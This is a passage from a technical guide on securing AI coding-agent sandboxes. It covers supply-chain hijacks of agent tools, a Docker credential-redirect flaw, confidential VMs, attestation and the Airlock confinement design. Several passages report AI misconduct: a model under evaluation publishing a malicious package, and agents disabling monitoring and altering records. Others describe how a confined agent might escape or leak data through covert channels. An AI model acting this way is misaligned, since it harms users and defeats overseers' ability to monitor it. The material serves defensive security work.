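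Delaying updates to an agent program can also leave users exposed to known flaws. Claude Code had three flaws that let a repository's settings take effect too early. Anthropic released the fixes in September 2025 (version 1.0.87), October 2025 (1.0.111) and January 2026 (2.0.65), according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration* (2026). A developer who stopped updating in August 2025 would probably still have all three flaws.

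The risk of updating quickly was clear on 22 April 2026, when attackers took over the official Docker Hub repository for KICS, a tool that scans configuration files for mistakes. According to VPN Central's *Checkmarx KICS Docker repo compromised in supply chain attack that exposed secrets*, the attackers added a malicious version 2.1.21 and replaced the images behind existing tags, including "latest" and "v2.1.20". Anyone who can push to a repository can move its tags to other images, so a user who had deliberately stayed on v2.1.20 could still have received the malicious image at her next download.

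A few weeks earlier, attackers had hijacked the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, and added a malicious dependency, according to Toomey in *Axios compromised, unpatchable Kubernetes vulns, and all things AI security*. Editor extensions can be compromised in the same way. Palo Alto Networks' *How Koi Protects Against Developer Supply Chains* describes attackers who used a developer's repository access to send a malicious update of an extension to two marketplaces. The extension ran hidden code when a user opened a workspace.

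Withdrawing a bad release quickly may not protect the secrets it exposed. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published container images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots first used the Amazon keys after a median of 51 seconds, and had used all of them within 15 minutes. These keys were in public images, so the timing may differ for keys that malware sends to one thief. But a user who learns of a hijack an hour later should assume that someone has already used their keys.

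### The package worms of May and June 2026

Two waves of worms (malware that spreads itself), called Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, spread through software packages in May and June 2026. SC Media, summarizing a report from the software security organization OWASP, says the first wave compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million total downloads. That total reflects the packages' popularity and doesn't measure how many people installed a malicious version. OpenAI confirmed that the attack compromised two employees' devices and stole a limited amount of credential material, and the company replaced certificates as a result. A later wave put backdoors in 32 Red Hat cloud-services packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

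The worms also used the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, an AI code editor. A hook left in one of these files can restart the malware in the next session even after the developer removes the bad package, so she also has to compare her agents' settings with a clean copy. Check Point, the security company that reported the three Claude Code flaws, argues that configuration files have effectively become "part of the execution layer".

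Claude Code's sandbox would stop a test command from changing most of these files, but it does not protect them if she installs the package in an ordinary terminal, because the installation script then has her full rights and can edit any settings file she can. Installing a project's packages inside the sandbox is safest, even when she types the command herself.

Malware can also misuse an agent that is already installed. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool, in an attack known as s1ngularity. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains that the malicious script looked for a coding agent on the computer and had it search for secrets. The agent worked normally, but it ran outside any sandbox, and the script could turn off its permission prompts. The secret-detection company GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets from 1,079 repositories, according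 to @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*. The attackers had published the packages directly to npm without provenance attestations, so an installer that required them would have rejected the packages.

### Hijacked releases of agent tools

Attackers have hijacked releases of agent tools too. In July 2025, somebody added malicious instructions to the source code of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon's automated release process then included them in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for the VS Code editor. Amazon blamed an access token in its build system that had too many permissions. It said a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, and released version 1.85.0 without the code. Checking the publisher would not have helped users, because the release came from Amazon.

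In June 2026, Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs reported that attackers had compromised the npm organization of Mastra, a framework for building agents. The attackers altered several packages to install a remote payload, according to the report's title in Plushcap, an index of company blogs. Anyone who can publish under an organization's name can change all of its packages, so a user of even one Mastra package depended on how well the whole organization protected its publishing rights.

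### How long a kernel fix takes to arrive

For the kernel, slow updates are probably the greater danger, because any command in a shared-kernel sandbox could exploit a known flaw. A fix protects the developer only after the kernel's developers publish it, Debian builds and tests a package, her laptop installs the package, and she restarts the laptop. She is exposed from the day the flaw becomes public until that restart, which people easily forget.

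Delays vary by distribution and by flaw, so she can learn more about her own laptop by measuring the delay for a few recent flaws than from an industry average. Debian's security tracker shows which package version fixed each flaw, and the package's changelog gives that version's date, which she can compare with the date of the original fix. The command `uname -v` shows which kernel version is running. If a newer kernel is installed but the command still shows the old one, she hasn't restarted.

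Suppliers sometimes offer temporary protection for machines that do not yet have a fix. In May 2026, Docker published instructions for protecting containers from a kernel flaw called Copy Fail, using seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux, which are Linux features that restrict programs. Without a new kernel, such measures can block known ways to reach the faulty code, but the flaw remains and may be reachable another way.

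### The Docker kit flaw

On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw that let an updated kit redirect a user's credentials. A kit tells Docker's credential broker where each key should go. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, an article on a Chinese technology site, explains how the check failed:

1. When the developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive her key.
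2. The kit could later change through an update, and the new version could name a different server.
3. On later runs, Docker checked only that she had approved the service, such as Anthropic. It did not compare the new server with the domains it had recorded.
4. The proxy then sent her real key to the new server without asking her.

The policy log recorded that Docker had allowed the connection, but not that the proxy had added a key, so an administrator reading it later would have seen an ordinary entry.

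PCQuest and IT之家 identify the flaw as CVE-2026-136998 and say it affected versions from 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0. Kennedy, who also reported the Mastra hijack, found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential. Thirteen services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google, shared the faulty code. The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

The microVM worked throughout, and the key never entered the sandbox. The mistake was treating approval of a service as approval of any address a kit gave for that service. A user's consent should cover a specific credential and destination together, and a change to either should require new consent. Version 0.55.0 enforces the destinations the user approved, separately for API keys and for OAuth logins (in which a service issues tokens after the user signs in). Docker now treats an approval with no destinations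 as missing.

Docker's developers already knew that a credential's destination mattered. NewReleases' *docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3* describes an earlier pre-release that, with a strict setting turned on, dropped credentials for domains the user had not approved. Version 0.51.0 also stopped supplying custom secrets that had no stated destination, but the built-in services had the flaw for almost four more weeks. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would have required the same check for every kind of credential, each time the broker used one.

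Claude Code had a comparable flaw, the last of the three that Anthropic fixed by January 2026. A repository's settings could change the address Claude Code sent its requests to. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying the program made such requests before it showed the trust prompt, and could leak the user's API key. In both products, a file from someone else determined where a secret was sent, and the user had no chance to object.

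Other controls on kits might not have helped. By default, Docker accepts kits only from Docker Hub, but many publishers can use it. The Hacker News' *Container Security* reports a two-year-old flaw in Docker Hub, fixed on 30 September 2026, that let one user push images as another, though Docker found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Since version 0.39.0, Docker has supported signed kits, and users can require a valid signature when a kit loads. Requiring one would stop an intruder who had taken over only the publisher's registry account, but a malicious publisher could still sign the update.

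Refusing to update Docker Sandboxes wouldn't have kept a developer safe either. Someone who stopped updating just before 0.43.0 would have avoided the kit flaw but kept an older one. stack.watch, a site that collects published flaws, lists one in versions 0.31.0 to 0.50.0 that could let a repository's Git settings start a program on the host, outside the microVM. By mid-November 2026, before the kit flaw became public, the site had listed 12 flaws in Docker Sandboxes for that year.

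Anyone who ran a third-party kit on an affected version should update and also replace any keys the kit could use. A normal bill is weak evidence that nobody stole them. In the Stony Brook experiment, the OpenAI keys saw little or no use for several weeks after some early tests, and then somebody emptied an account in less than a day. The researchers suspect that thieves hold such keys until they find a buyer.

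### Tools that change without an update

Pinning a file does not help if the file fetches its instructions from elsewhere. Knostic's *The Source Looked Clean. The Binary Wasn't* describes an editor extension that ran a command stored in a remote file. The remote file's owner could change the command at any time without publishing a new version of the extension, so the extension's hash would have stayed the same. Knostic sells security products, but its account of this design does not depend on how common such extensions are.

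A remote MCP server's code runs outside the developer's machine, so the operator can change what a tool does at any time after the developer approves it. An agent program could store a hash of each tool's description and ask for her approval again when the description changes. That would catch new instructions planted in the description, but the operator could still change the tool's behaviour or replies without changing the description. When she approves a tool, she is therefore trusting the operator and anyone who might take over the operator's server.

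The set of connected tools can also change during a session. Since version 0.38.0, Docker Sandboxes has included tools that find registered MCP servers and attach them to a sandbox. If the agent can use these tools, the developer should assume that it can reach every server she has registered, and remove any she no longer needs. Anthropic can presumably also change the supervisor in Claude Code's auto mode without updating her laptop, because the supervisor is a model on Anthropic's servers.

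### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy guards against a different kind of bad update, and most have a cost.

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | A change to a release she has already accepted | Flaws in that release, and code it fetches later |
| Waiting before installing | Hijacks that others discover during the wait | Slower discoveries, and flaws that attackers exploit during the wait |
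| Staged rollout | Harm to most users, if the vendor notices a problem early | Harm to the first group |
| Renewed consent | New permissions or destinations that she did not expect | Misuse of permissions she has already granted |
| Public release log | Secret releases aimed at one person, if her installer requires an entry | Malicious releases that appear in the log and that nobody examines |

The right waiting period depends on how quickly other people find hijacks. SC Media reports that in 2026 an Anthropic model under evaluation published a malicious Python package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. A one-day wait would have protected all of them. Freund reported the xz backdoor about five weeks after its release, so a one-week wait would not have helped. If everybody waited, there would be fewer victims to report hijacks, though companies that automatically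 scan new packages would still find some.

Waiting to install updates also delays genuine fixes. The developer can make an exception when a release fixes a flaw that affects her, but she should confirm this in the project's security notice or an independent database, because attackers can call their own release an urgent security fix.

Vendors mostly control staged rollouts, but a user can sometimes choose a later group. Anthropic offers a "stable" channel for Claude Code that usually runs about a week behind the newest release. This is a reasonable compromise for a program that changes often and runs with the user's full permissions.

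Asking users to consent again works only if the prompts are rare and specific. Docker warned that users of version 0.54.0 might have to confirm existing kit permissions again because it had strengthened its internal checks. The reason was good, but a user who sees several prompts when nothing in her kits has changed may approve the next one without reading it. A useful prompt would show the old and new destinations side by side.

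### A rule for each channel

The developer can't review every update, so her rules for accepting updates should depend on how much damage a bad release could do and how many other people check it first.

- *Debian packages and the kernel.* Install security updates automatically and restart promptly when they include a kernel. A hostile agent can already attack the kernel, and several people at Debian handle a fix before it reaches her.
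- *A vendor's apt repository.* Let it supply only the product she added it for.
- *npm packages outside the sandbox, such as Anthropic's wrapper.* Install them from a lock file and wait about a week before accepting new versions. npm's `min-release-age` setting can enforce the wait.
- *Homebrew.* Upgrade the sandbox's components by name, after reading the release notes, instead of upgrading everything at once.
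- *The agent program.* Use a slower release channel if there is one, but don't stay on an old version for months.
- *Container images.* Name each image by its hash, and choose a new hash on a fixed schedule so that the image doesn't go stale.
- *Docker kits.* Use version 0.55.0 or later, require signatures, and read the destination for each credential. Give the broker narrow tokens as well. In the second round of the Stony Brook experiment, nobody consumed any tokens with the OpenAI and Anthropic keys whose permissions the researchers had restricted.
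- *Editor extensions.* Remove those she doesn't need and turn off automatic updates for the rest, then update them together about once a month, or sooner for a security fix.
- *Remote MCP servers.* Connect them only for tasks that need them, and send them only data and credentials that she could afford to lose if the operator changed the tool that day.

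## Hosted sandboxes and hardware attestation

A hosted sandbox runs the agent's commands on the provider's servers. The developer uploads her project and later fetches the changed files. A command that escapes the sandbox ends up on a provider's server instead of her laptop, but she can no longer check the host's kernel, choose its settings or delay an update. The provider can change any part of the sandbox without telling her, just as the operator of a remote MCP server can change that server.

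### What leaves the trusted set and what enters it

Moving to a hosted sandbox strengthens the promise about host files the most. A command that exploits a flaw in the provider's kernel does not gain access to the user's laptop, so that kernel is outside the TCB for this promise. Her review of the agent's changes stays in the TCB because she may later run the edited files on the laptop.

The promises about project data, secrets and outsiders now depend on people and programs she has never seen:

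- *The control plane* is the software that creates sandboxes and gives each one its policy, files and secrets. Whoever controls it can loosen her policy or attach her files to another sandbox.
- *The provider's staff* include administrators who can normally read the memory and disk of any ordinary virtual machine on their servers.
- *The separation between customers* matters because a stranger's agent may run on the same server. A kernel flaw on her laptop helps only code that reaches her laptop, but on a shared server it may help any customer's code reach hers.
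- *Images* are the ready-made file systems from which sandboxes start. An image that contains only compilers and other tools adds nothing to the TCB, since the policy already treats everything inside the sandbox as hostile. An image that contains part of the enforcement does belong there.

### What providers disclose

Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes on claude.ai in gVisor containers, on infrastructure isolated from its other systems. Each session gets a temporary file system, so a file planted in one session can't carry over to the next. To protect its own systems and keep customers apart, Anthropic focused most of its security work before launch on network configuration, authentication between internal services, and the software that starts and manages containers. A customer can't inspect any of that from inside a container. Anthropic's description of the design leaves out who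 builds the images and which employees can access a running container.

Amazon says that Firecracker isolates AgentCore Code Interpreter, and it lets customers choose the network mode and attached permissions. Customers can therefore check more of the setup, though the dispute over DNS lookups showed that a network mode's label can be misleading.

A company can also host sandboxes for its own staff. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes running OpenShell on a remote Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers managed together to run containers. The company then knows who has access and can choose the images. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* lists settings for the default sandbox image and for how the enforcement program gets into each sandbox. However, the cluster's administrators become part of the TCB. They can change a running sandbox's network policy, but changing its file or process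 limits requires a new sandbox. If a sandbox fails to fetch new settings, it keeps the last ones that worked, so a permission withdrawn during an outage may stay in force until the connection returns.

Providers say the most about their isolation technology, which is also the part that outsiders have tested most. A customer learns more by asking who can change the control plane, whether staff access leaves a record she can see, and whether she can pin an image by its hash. The answers are still only the provider's statements, but hardware attestation can replace some of them with evidence.

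### Confidential virtual machines and remote attestation

Like an ordinary virtual machine, a *confidential virtual machine* protects the host from the guest, but it also protects the guest from the host. The processor encrypts the guest's memory, and according to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the keys stay in dedicated hardware where no software can read them, including the cloud provider's. The provider's hypervisor can therefore run the machine without being able to read its contents. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) traces the idea from Intel's SGX, which protected single processes, to AMD's SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel's TDX in 2021, which protect whole virtual machines running unmodified programs. Arm's equivalent is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

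Before the developer uploads her project, she needs to know that she is dealing with such a machine and that it runs the software she expects. *Remote attestation* provides signed evidence of this. Details vary by manufacturer, but the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. *Challenge.* A program on her laptop, the verifier, sends a new random number. The reply must contain it, so the provider can't reuse an old report.
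2. *Measurement.* As the machine starts, trusted hardware or firmware hashes each layer of software as it loads.
3. *Report.* The machine creates a temporary pair of keys. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the random number and the public key.
4. *Signature check.* The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the processor's manufacturer.
5. *Comparison.* The verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects.
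6. *Release.* If everything matches, the verifier sends the project and any secrets over a connection that only the holder of the temporary private key can read.

The temporary key closes a gap. Without it, a dishonest server could forward a genuine machine's report and collect the developer's secrets itself.

A common way to combine the measurements is a chain of hashes. If the machine loads components *x₁* to *xₙ*, it starts with *m₀* = 0 and computes

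*mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(xᵢ))*

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. A change to any component, or to their order, changes the final value *mₙ*, and software that loads later cannot undo an earlier step.

Knowing what *mₙ* should be is the hard part. If the provider supplies the expected value, a match shows only that the provider runs what it claims to run. *2cVM* argues that a verifier who doesn't want to trust the provider blindly must reconstruct the chain and check every link. This requires open formats and preferably open source code for the firmware, the boot software and the verification service itself. Provenance attestations and reproducible builds help by connecting a hash to source code that somebody can read. Remote attestation then connects the same hash to a running machine.

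Reference values also go out of date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists their freshness among the things that determine how strong the evidence is, along with the hardware's implementation and trust in its manufacturer. A verifier using last year's values might accept a version with a known flaw and reject the one that fixes it.

### What a valid report leaves open

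A program can have a valid measurement and still be flawed. If Docker had run its sandbox's network resolver in an attested machine, the version that ignored the allowlist would have passed every check. An attacker can also compromise a program after it starts, without changing the measurements taken at startup. And if the measurements cover the enforcement program but not its policy, the program may enforce the wrong rules and still pass attestation.

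Attestation gives no evidence of honest behaviour either. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that protected hardware will faithfully execute whatever code it receives and cannot verify that an agent's intent was legitimate. A confidential virtual machine also protects a hostile agent inside it from inspection by the host. This would worsen the monitoring problem that companies already had with Cowork's ordinary virtual machine.

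Some designs attest more than the starting state. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that separately attests the platform, the model and the tools, so that a provider can't quietly substitute a tampered version of any of them. This could help with remote MCP servers. The paper also uses formal methods to check that a successful attestation means the user is connected to a genuine Omega system, assuming that the manufacturers' own attestation works.

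*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) also records an agent's actions, so that regulators can check a company's agent without seeing its model. An attested monitor compares each tool call with a list of expected actions for the task, then records whether it allowed the call. Several regulators can verify the same record without trusting each other. But KNOX uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with a regulation, and while the record can prove which model made the judgement, it can't prove that the judgement was right.

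Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that need physical access to the machine. That exclusion matters more in a hosted sandbox than on a laptop, because the provider has physical access to the machine. Encryption should defeat an employee who only reads the memory chips, but one who can tamper with the hardware has more ways to attack.

### The four parts of OpenShell

A confidential virtual machine keeps the host out, but the developer still needs something to keep the agent in. Airlock, a design that researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, tries to do both. It builds on NVIDIA's OpenShell, which has four main parts:

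- The *gateway* is the control plane, and the only part that users talk to. It takes their policies and credentials, and passes questions and answers between them and the agent.
- The *supervisor* makes the decisions at run time. Each sandbox has its own. It checks outgoing requests against the policy, adds credentials, opens the real connections and relays the data.
- The *broker* is a small process without special privileges that runs inside the sandbox and starts the agent. It uses seccomp to catch the agent's network calls, which it forwards to the supervisor, and Landlock to limit which files the agent can open.
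- The *compute driver* creates the sandbox and the supervisor, for example as two containers, and blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

In NVIDIA's documentation from May 2026, the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and started the agent. By October, NVIDIA described a supervisor that enforces the policy and keeps the real credentials outside the agent's workload. This makes the supervisor harder for the agent to reach, but if the two run in separate containers on one server, they still share a kernel, so Red Hat's objection from July still applies.

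OpenShell also includes a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check whether a proposed policy grants more than the operator allows. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, NVIDIA had agents try to obtain write access to a protected code repository over ten half-hour sessions and two longer ones. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. But the proposal was malformed, so the rejection may be little evidence of how well the prover would catch a well-formed one.

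### Three places to put the supervisor

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, assume that the agent will escape its container and take control of the kernel beneath it. They also assume that the host is malicious and may cooperate with the agent. They then compare three places for the supervisor:

| Placement | If the agent controls the kernel it runs on | If the host is malicious |
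|---|---|---|
| In software on the host | The supervisor falls too if it shares that kernel; otherwise the hypervisor still separates them | The supervisor falls |
| In one confidential virtual machine with the agent | The supervisor falls | The hardware protects the supervisor |
| In its own confidential virtual machine | The supervisor keeps enforcing the policy | The hardware protects the supervisor, though the host can stop it running |

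Airlock uses the last of these. The agent, its tools and the broker run in one machine, called the workload machine. The gateway, the supervisor and the compute driver run in another, called the Airlock machine. The workload machine has no usable network card or disk, only a simulated socket device and a simulated file system that the Airlock machine serves.

When the developer's test run tries to download a package, the broker catches the call and forwards it to the supervisor in the Airlock machine. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request, opens the connection through its own network card, and replaces any placeholder credential with the real one. An agent that takes over the broker can send the supervisor any request, but the supervisor applies the same checks. File requests go to a policy engine in the Airlock machine, so the engine can limit every process in the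 workload, including the broker.

This works only if the workload machine has no other way out. In Arm's design, trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) controls which memory each confidential machine can use. Airlock uses rules in the RMM that let the workload share memory only with the Airlock machine. Nobody can change these rules once they are in place, and the Airlock machine's attestation report includes them. A verifier can thus check the enforcing software, identify the workload it controls, and confirm that the workload shares memory with no other machine.

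### What Airlock guarantees

Abdollahi and colleagues claim that their design provides four guarantees as long as the trusted parts work as intended. The policy still applies to file and network requests through the two devices after the agent takes over its machine. The agent can't directly read credentials that stay in the Airlock machine. The host can't read or alter what passes between the two machines. A hostile agent can't change the audit log.

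Some agents in recent incidents had disabled monitoring and altered records, so the Airlock machine sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger confirms its record. File accesses don't wait, so an attacker who takes over the Airlock machine could hide the last few seconds of them, but nothing older. This guarantee requires the customer to trust the ledger too. If Microsoft also hosts the agent, the customer depends on one company both to run the agent and to record what it does.

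Airlock does not prevent misuse of a service that the policy allows, so it would not by itself have stopped the Cowork upload to an attacker's account. It also doesn't cover physical attacks, denial of service or every hidden channel. For example, the workload still sends some device requests to the host, and an agent that cooperates with a malicious host could encode data in the values or timing of those requests.

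### The cost, on hardware without the feature

No commercial processor with CCA was available when Abdollahi and colleagues did their work, so they checked that the software worked on an emulator, then measured its speed on a Radxa development board that imitates the confidential machines in software. The board lacks the hardware protection that the guarantees depend on. The results therefore only estimate how much Airlock slows performance, and the case for its security rests on an analysis of the design rather than on attacks it has withstood.

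They ran an agent called OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, without the audit log at first:

| Measure | OpenShell in one confidential machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Part spent waiting for the model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s |
| Part spent on local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |

Local work took a third longer, but total time rose by only 7% because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The connection between the two machines carried 51 to 70% less data per second than an ordinary local socket, although very short messages were slightly faster. Throughput was 35% lower for small file writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued. A test suite that moves a lot of data through the network would probably slow down more than these tasks did.

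Adding the audit log raised the mean to 95.0 seconds, mostly because each new connection waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger. The baseline already ran inside a confidential machine, so these figures exclude the overhead of moving from an ordinary machine to a confidential one. Abdollahi and colleagues expect real hardware to be faster. Hiding the signals between the machines from the host would require a newer interrupt controller than the board's, and a version for Intel or AMD processors would require those companies' help.

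### Did the trusted set shrink or move?

Airlock's trusted set consists of the processor, its firmware and the entire Airlock machine. The developers added 629 lines of code to the RMM. They also wrote about 8,800 lines for the Airlock machine, including the file server, the policy engine, the audit log and the new compute driver. Somebody could review that much code carefully, and most of it is in Rust, which prevents many memory errors.

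Besides those additions, the Airlock machine runs a complete Linux kernel and OpenShell's existing supervisor, and the RMM and the rest of the firmware also predate Airlock. The kernel alone is far larger than everything the developers wrote. This set is hard to call small in Anderson's sense, because nobody can test all of it.

The gain also depends on the promise:

| Promise | Does it still depend on the host's kernel and hypervisor? |
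|---|---|
| Host files | Yes, because a flaw in how the host handles the workload's remaining requests could let the agent out |
| Project data | Partly, because an agent that reaches the host could send data out through it |
| Secrets | No, for credentials that stay in the Airlock machine |
| Outsiders | Partly, because an agent that reaches the host could use any network connection the host still has |

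The developer no longer has to trust some important parts of the system to keep secrets safe. A provider's administrator who controls the host's software can no longer read the developer's tokens, and neither can an agent that escapes onto the host. For the other promises, the developer must still trust much of the same code, or another large body of code in its place.

Exposure matters as well as size. The Linux kernel in the Airlock machine is much less exposed than the kernel in a shared-kernel sandbox, because the agent can't make system calls to it and can only send requests to the two devices. A carefully built microVM with a proxy on the host has a similarly narrow connection, so Airlock's advantage over that design comes mainly from its protection against the host. A developer who runs an agent on her own laptop has to trust that laptop anyway, so she would gain less than a company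 that sends its secrets to a cloud provider. The file server also deserves close review, since Airlock uses a shared file system and Firecracker's designers avoided those because of their complexity.

### Enforcement on a separate card

NVIDIA offers another way to move enforcement away from the agent's kernel. Its Sentry software runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a card with its own processors that handles a server's network traffic. In systems built this way, the card sits on the server's only path to the model, so an agent that gets past OpenShell still can't reach the model without going through the card (NVIDIA, 2026). By NVIDIA's own figure, Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds, but that may still be long enough for a short request containing a key to leave.

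Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes Sentry as optional. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that the wider architecture can run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A provider could offer OpenShell without the card, so anyone buying a hosted service should ask which parts it includes.

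Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a card like this could eventually do the Airlock machine's job. It would have to attest to its identity and software, protect the data between it and the workload, and be the workload's only route out. Without that attestation, a card in the provider's server may confine the agent well, but the customer must still trust the provider's claim about which policy it enforces.

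## Measuring the trusted components and choosing a setup for a given threat

The developer now has a list of trusted components, with notes on who built each one and who can change it. To choose between two sandboxes, she has to compare their lists. Counting entries is a poor comparison, because bubblewrap and the whole Linux kernel would each count as one. Several better measures exist, but people tend to draw broader conclusions from them than they support.

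### Lines of code

Anderson wanted a checking mechanism small enough for people to test completely, so its size is usually measured in lines of code. Debian publishes line counts for its source packages, including bubblewrap and QEMU. Agache and colleagues reported about 50,000 lines for Firecracker in 2020. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025), a paper about a system for running short cloud programs, gives newer figures for Firecracker and gVisor. The table also includes seL4, a tiny operating system kernel whose developers published a machine-checked proof in 2009 that its C code matches its specification.

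| Software | Version or year | Lines | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 7.2-rc1, June 2026 | 32.4 million | All drivers and processor types, without comments and blank lines |
| QEMU | 10.2.2 | 4.57 million of C | Debian's whole source package |
| Firecracker | 2025 | About 68,000 of Rust | The whole program |
| gVisor | 2025 | About 38,000 of Go | Without other developers' packages |
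| seL4 | 2009 | 8,700 of C and 600 of assembly | The kernel |
| bubblewrap | 0.11.1 | 4,545 of C | The program, in Debian's package |

These line counts are approximate. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the Linux blogger sk ran four counting tools on the same source code and got totals between 40.4 and 43.2 million lines, including comments and blanks. One tool skipped a type of file that describes hardware, and another counted every file. QEMU's figure is too high for comparing monitors because the package also contains firmware. Debian's listing for an earlier version includes a small C library. The personal blog post *mini sentry* gives 200,000 lines for gVisor, five times the figure in the table.

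The Linux total also includes a lot of code that never runs on the developer's laptop. For example, the driver for AMD graphics cards has about 6.35 million lines, according to sk, and a laptop without an AMD card doesn't load it.

A line count is still a good guide to whether somebody could read the whole program. One person could read bubblewrap carefully in a week or two, which nobody could do with Linux. But the Linux kernel enforces bubblewrap's restrictions, so a developer who relies on bubblewrap's 4,545 lines also relies on the kernel. Firecracker and gVisor run on Linux too. Of the programs in the table, only seL4 could replace the Linux kernel, and its proof took about 20 person-years. Ordinary developer tools would still need Linux, or something like it, running on top of seL4.

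Counting the lines that handle hostile input is more useful than counting every line. Dandelion has about 12,000 lines, of which about 2,000 directly concern isolation or untrusted code. The parser that reads an untrusted program's output has only 100, and a reviewer with one day should start there. In an agent sandbox, the reviewer should start with the proxy's parser and the wrapper's code for resolving paths.

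### How much host code actually runs

A large kernel would matter less if a sandbox used only a small part of it. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) measured how much host kernel code ran under Linux containers, gVisor and Firecracker, with ordinary Linux processes as the baseline. They ran four simple workloads, for the processor, the network, memory and file writing, for ten minutes each, and used the tool lcov to record every line that ran at least once. To reduce noise, they discounted lines that ran just as often on an idle machine.

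| Platform | Host-kernel lines run | Share of 806,318 lines | Compared with containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 63,163 | 7.8% | 30% fewer |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.6% | 15% fewer |
| Linux containers | 90,595 | 11.2% | – |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.3% | 1% more |

Both gVisor and Firecracker handle most system calls outside the host kernel, yet both ran more host kernel code than an unsandboxed process. The study suggests several reasons.

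The new layer needs its own services from the host. In the processor test, Firecracker ran about 6,100 lines of KVM's processor-specific code and gVisor about 3,500, while containers ran almost none. gVisor was using KVM to catch system calls, which is not its default method today. Isolation also adds checks to functions that an ordinary process already uses. For example, it adds accounting to limit each sandbox's share of the disk.

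gVisor duplicates work as well. Although it has its own network stack, the host still parsed some packets before routing them, and gVisor ran about 19,000 lines of the host's networking code, against about 20,400 for containers and 12,400 for Firecracker. When a program asks gVisor for memory, the Sentry fetches it from the host in 16-megabyte chunks. In the memory test, the kernel's main function for this ran more than a million times for containers but only 5,382 times for gVisor. The calls fell by more than 99%, but the lines behind them still ran, and coverage counts a line once however often it runs.

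These results don't show that gVisor is no safer than a container. The study ran harmless workloads, so it measured the code that normal use needs, whereas an attacker looks for code that normal use avoids. A hostile program can call that code directly in a container but not under gVisor. Anjali and colleagues say their coverage figures only hint at a platform's security, and suggest measuring all the code that each platform could reach. The software versions they tested are also from early 2020.

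The study shows that a user must still trust code after it is moved out of the kernel. The kernel's version often still runs, and the user now depends on the replacement too.

### Width of the interface

The number of system calls a sandbox permits is a rough measure of how much an attacker can reach. Linux had about 350 at the time of the 2020 study, and Docker's default filter blocked 44 of them. gVisor's Sentry could use 53 of the host's system calls, or 68 with host networking, and Firecracker could use 36. These counts depend on the version and configuration. Agache and colleagues, also in 2020, reported 24 for Firecracker's filter, and *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox engines, gives 84 for gVisor.

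Some system calls expose far more code than others, so it matters which ones remain available. Firecracker's stricter filter also checks the values passed to a call. According to gVisor, the Sentry may not use the host's calls for starting a program or opening a network connection, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry lacks two of the most useful calls. Code inside the sandbox can still do both things because the Sentry provides its own versions of those calls.

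By this measure, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux is very wide. Its optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets but leaves nearly all other system calls open, including some that Docker's default filter blocks.

### Privilege

The same code can be harmless or dangerous depending on its permissions. For example, some systems install bubblewrap "setuid root", so it runs with administrator rights whoever starts it, and a flaw in it could give any user of the machine extra rights. Without that setting, according to bubblewrap's security policy, it isn't a boundary between the user and the operating system, because a malicious user could write an equivalent tool.

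releasealert.dev, a site that collects release notices, lists a flaw in versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 that let a user misuse bubblewrap's administrator rights during set-up. It affects only setuid installations, and version 0.11.2 fixes it. The developer can run `ls -l /usr/bin/bwrap` and look for an "s" among the owner's permissions. If there is none, this flaw doesn't affect her, though bubblewrap stays in her TCB because a mistake in it could still leave out a restriction.

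### Flaw history and age

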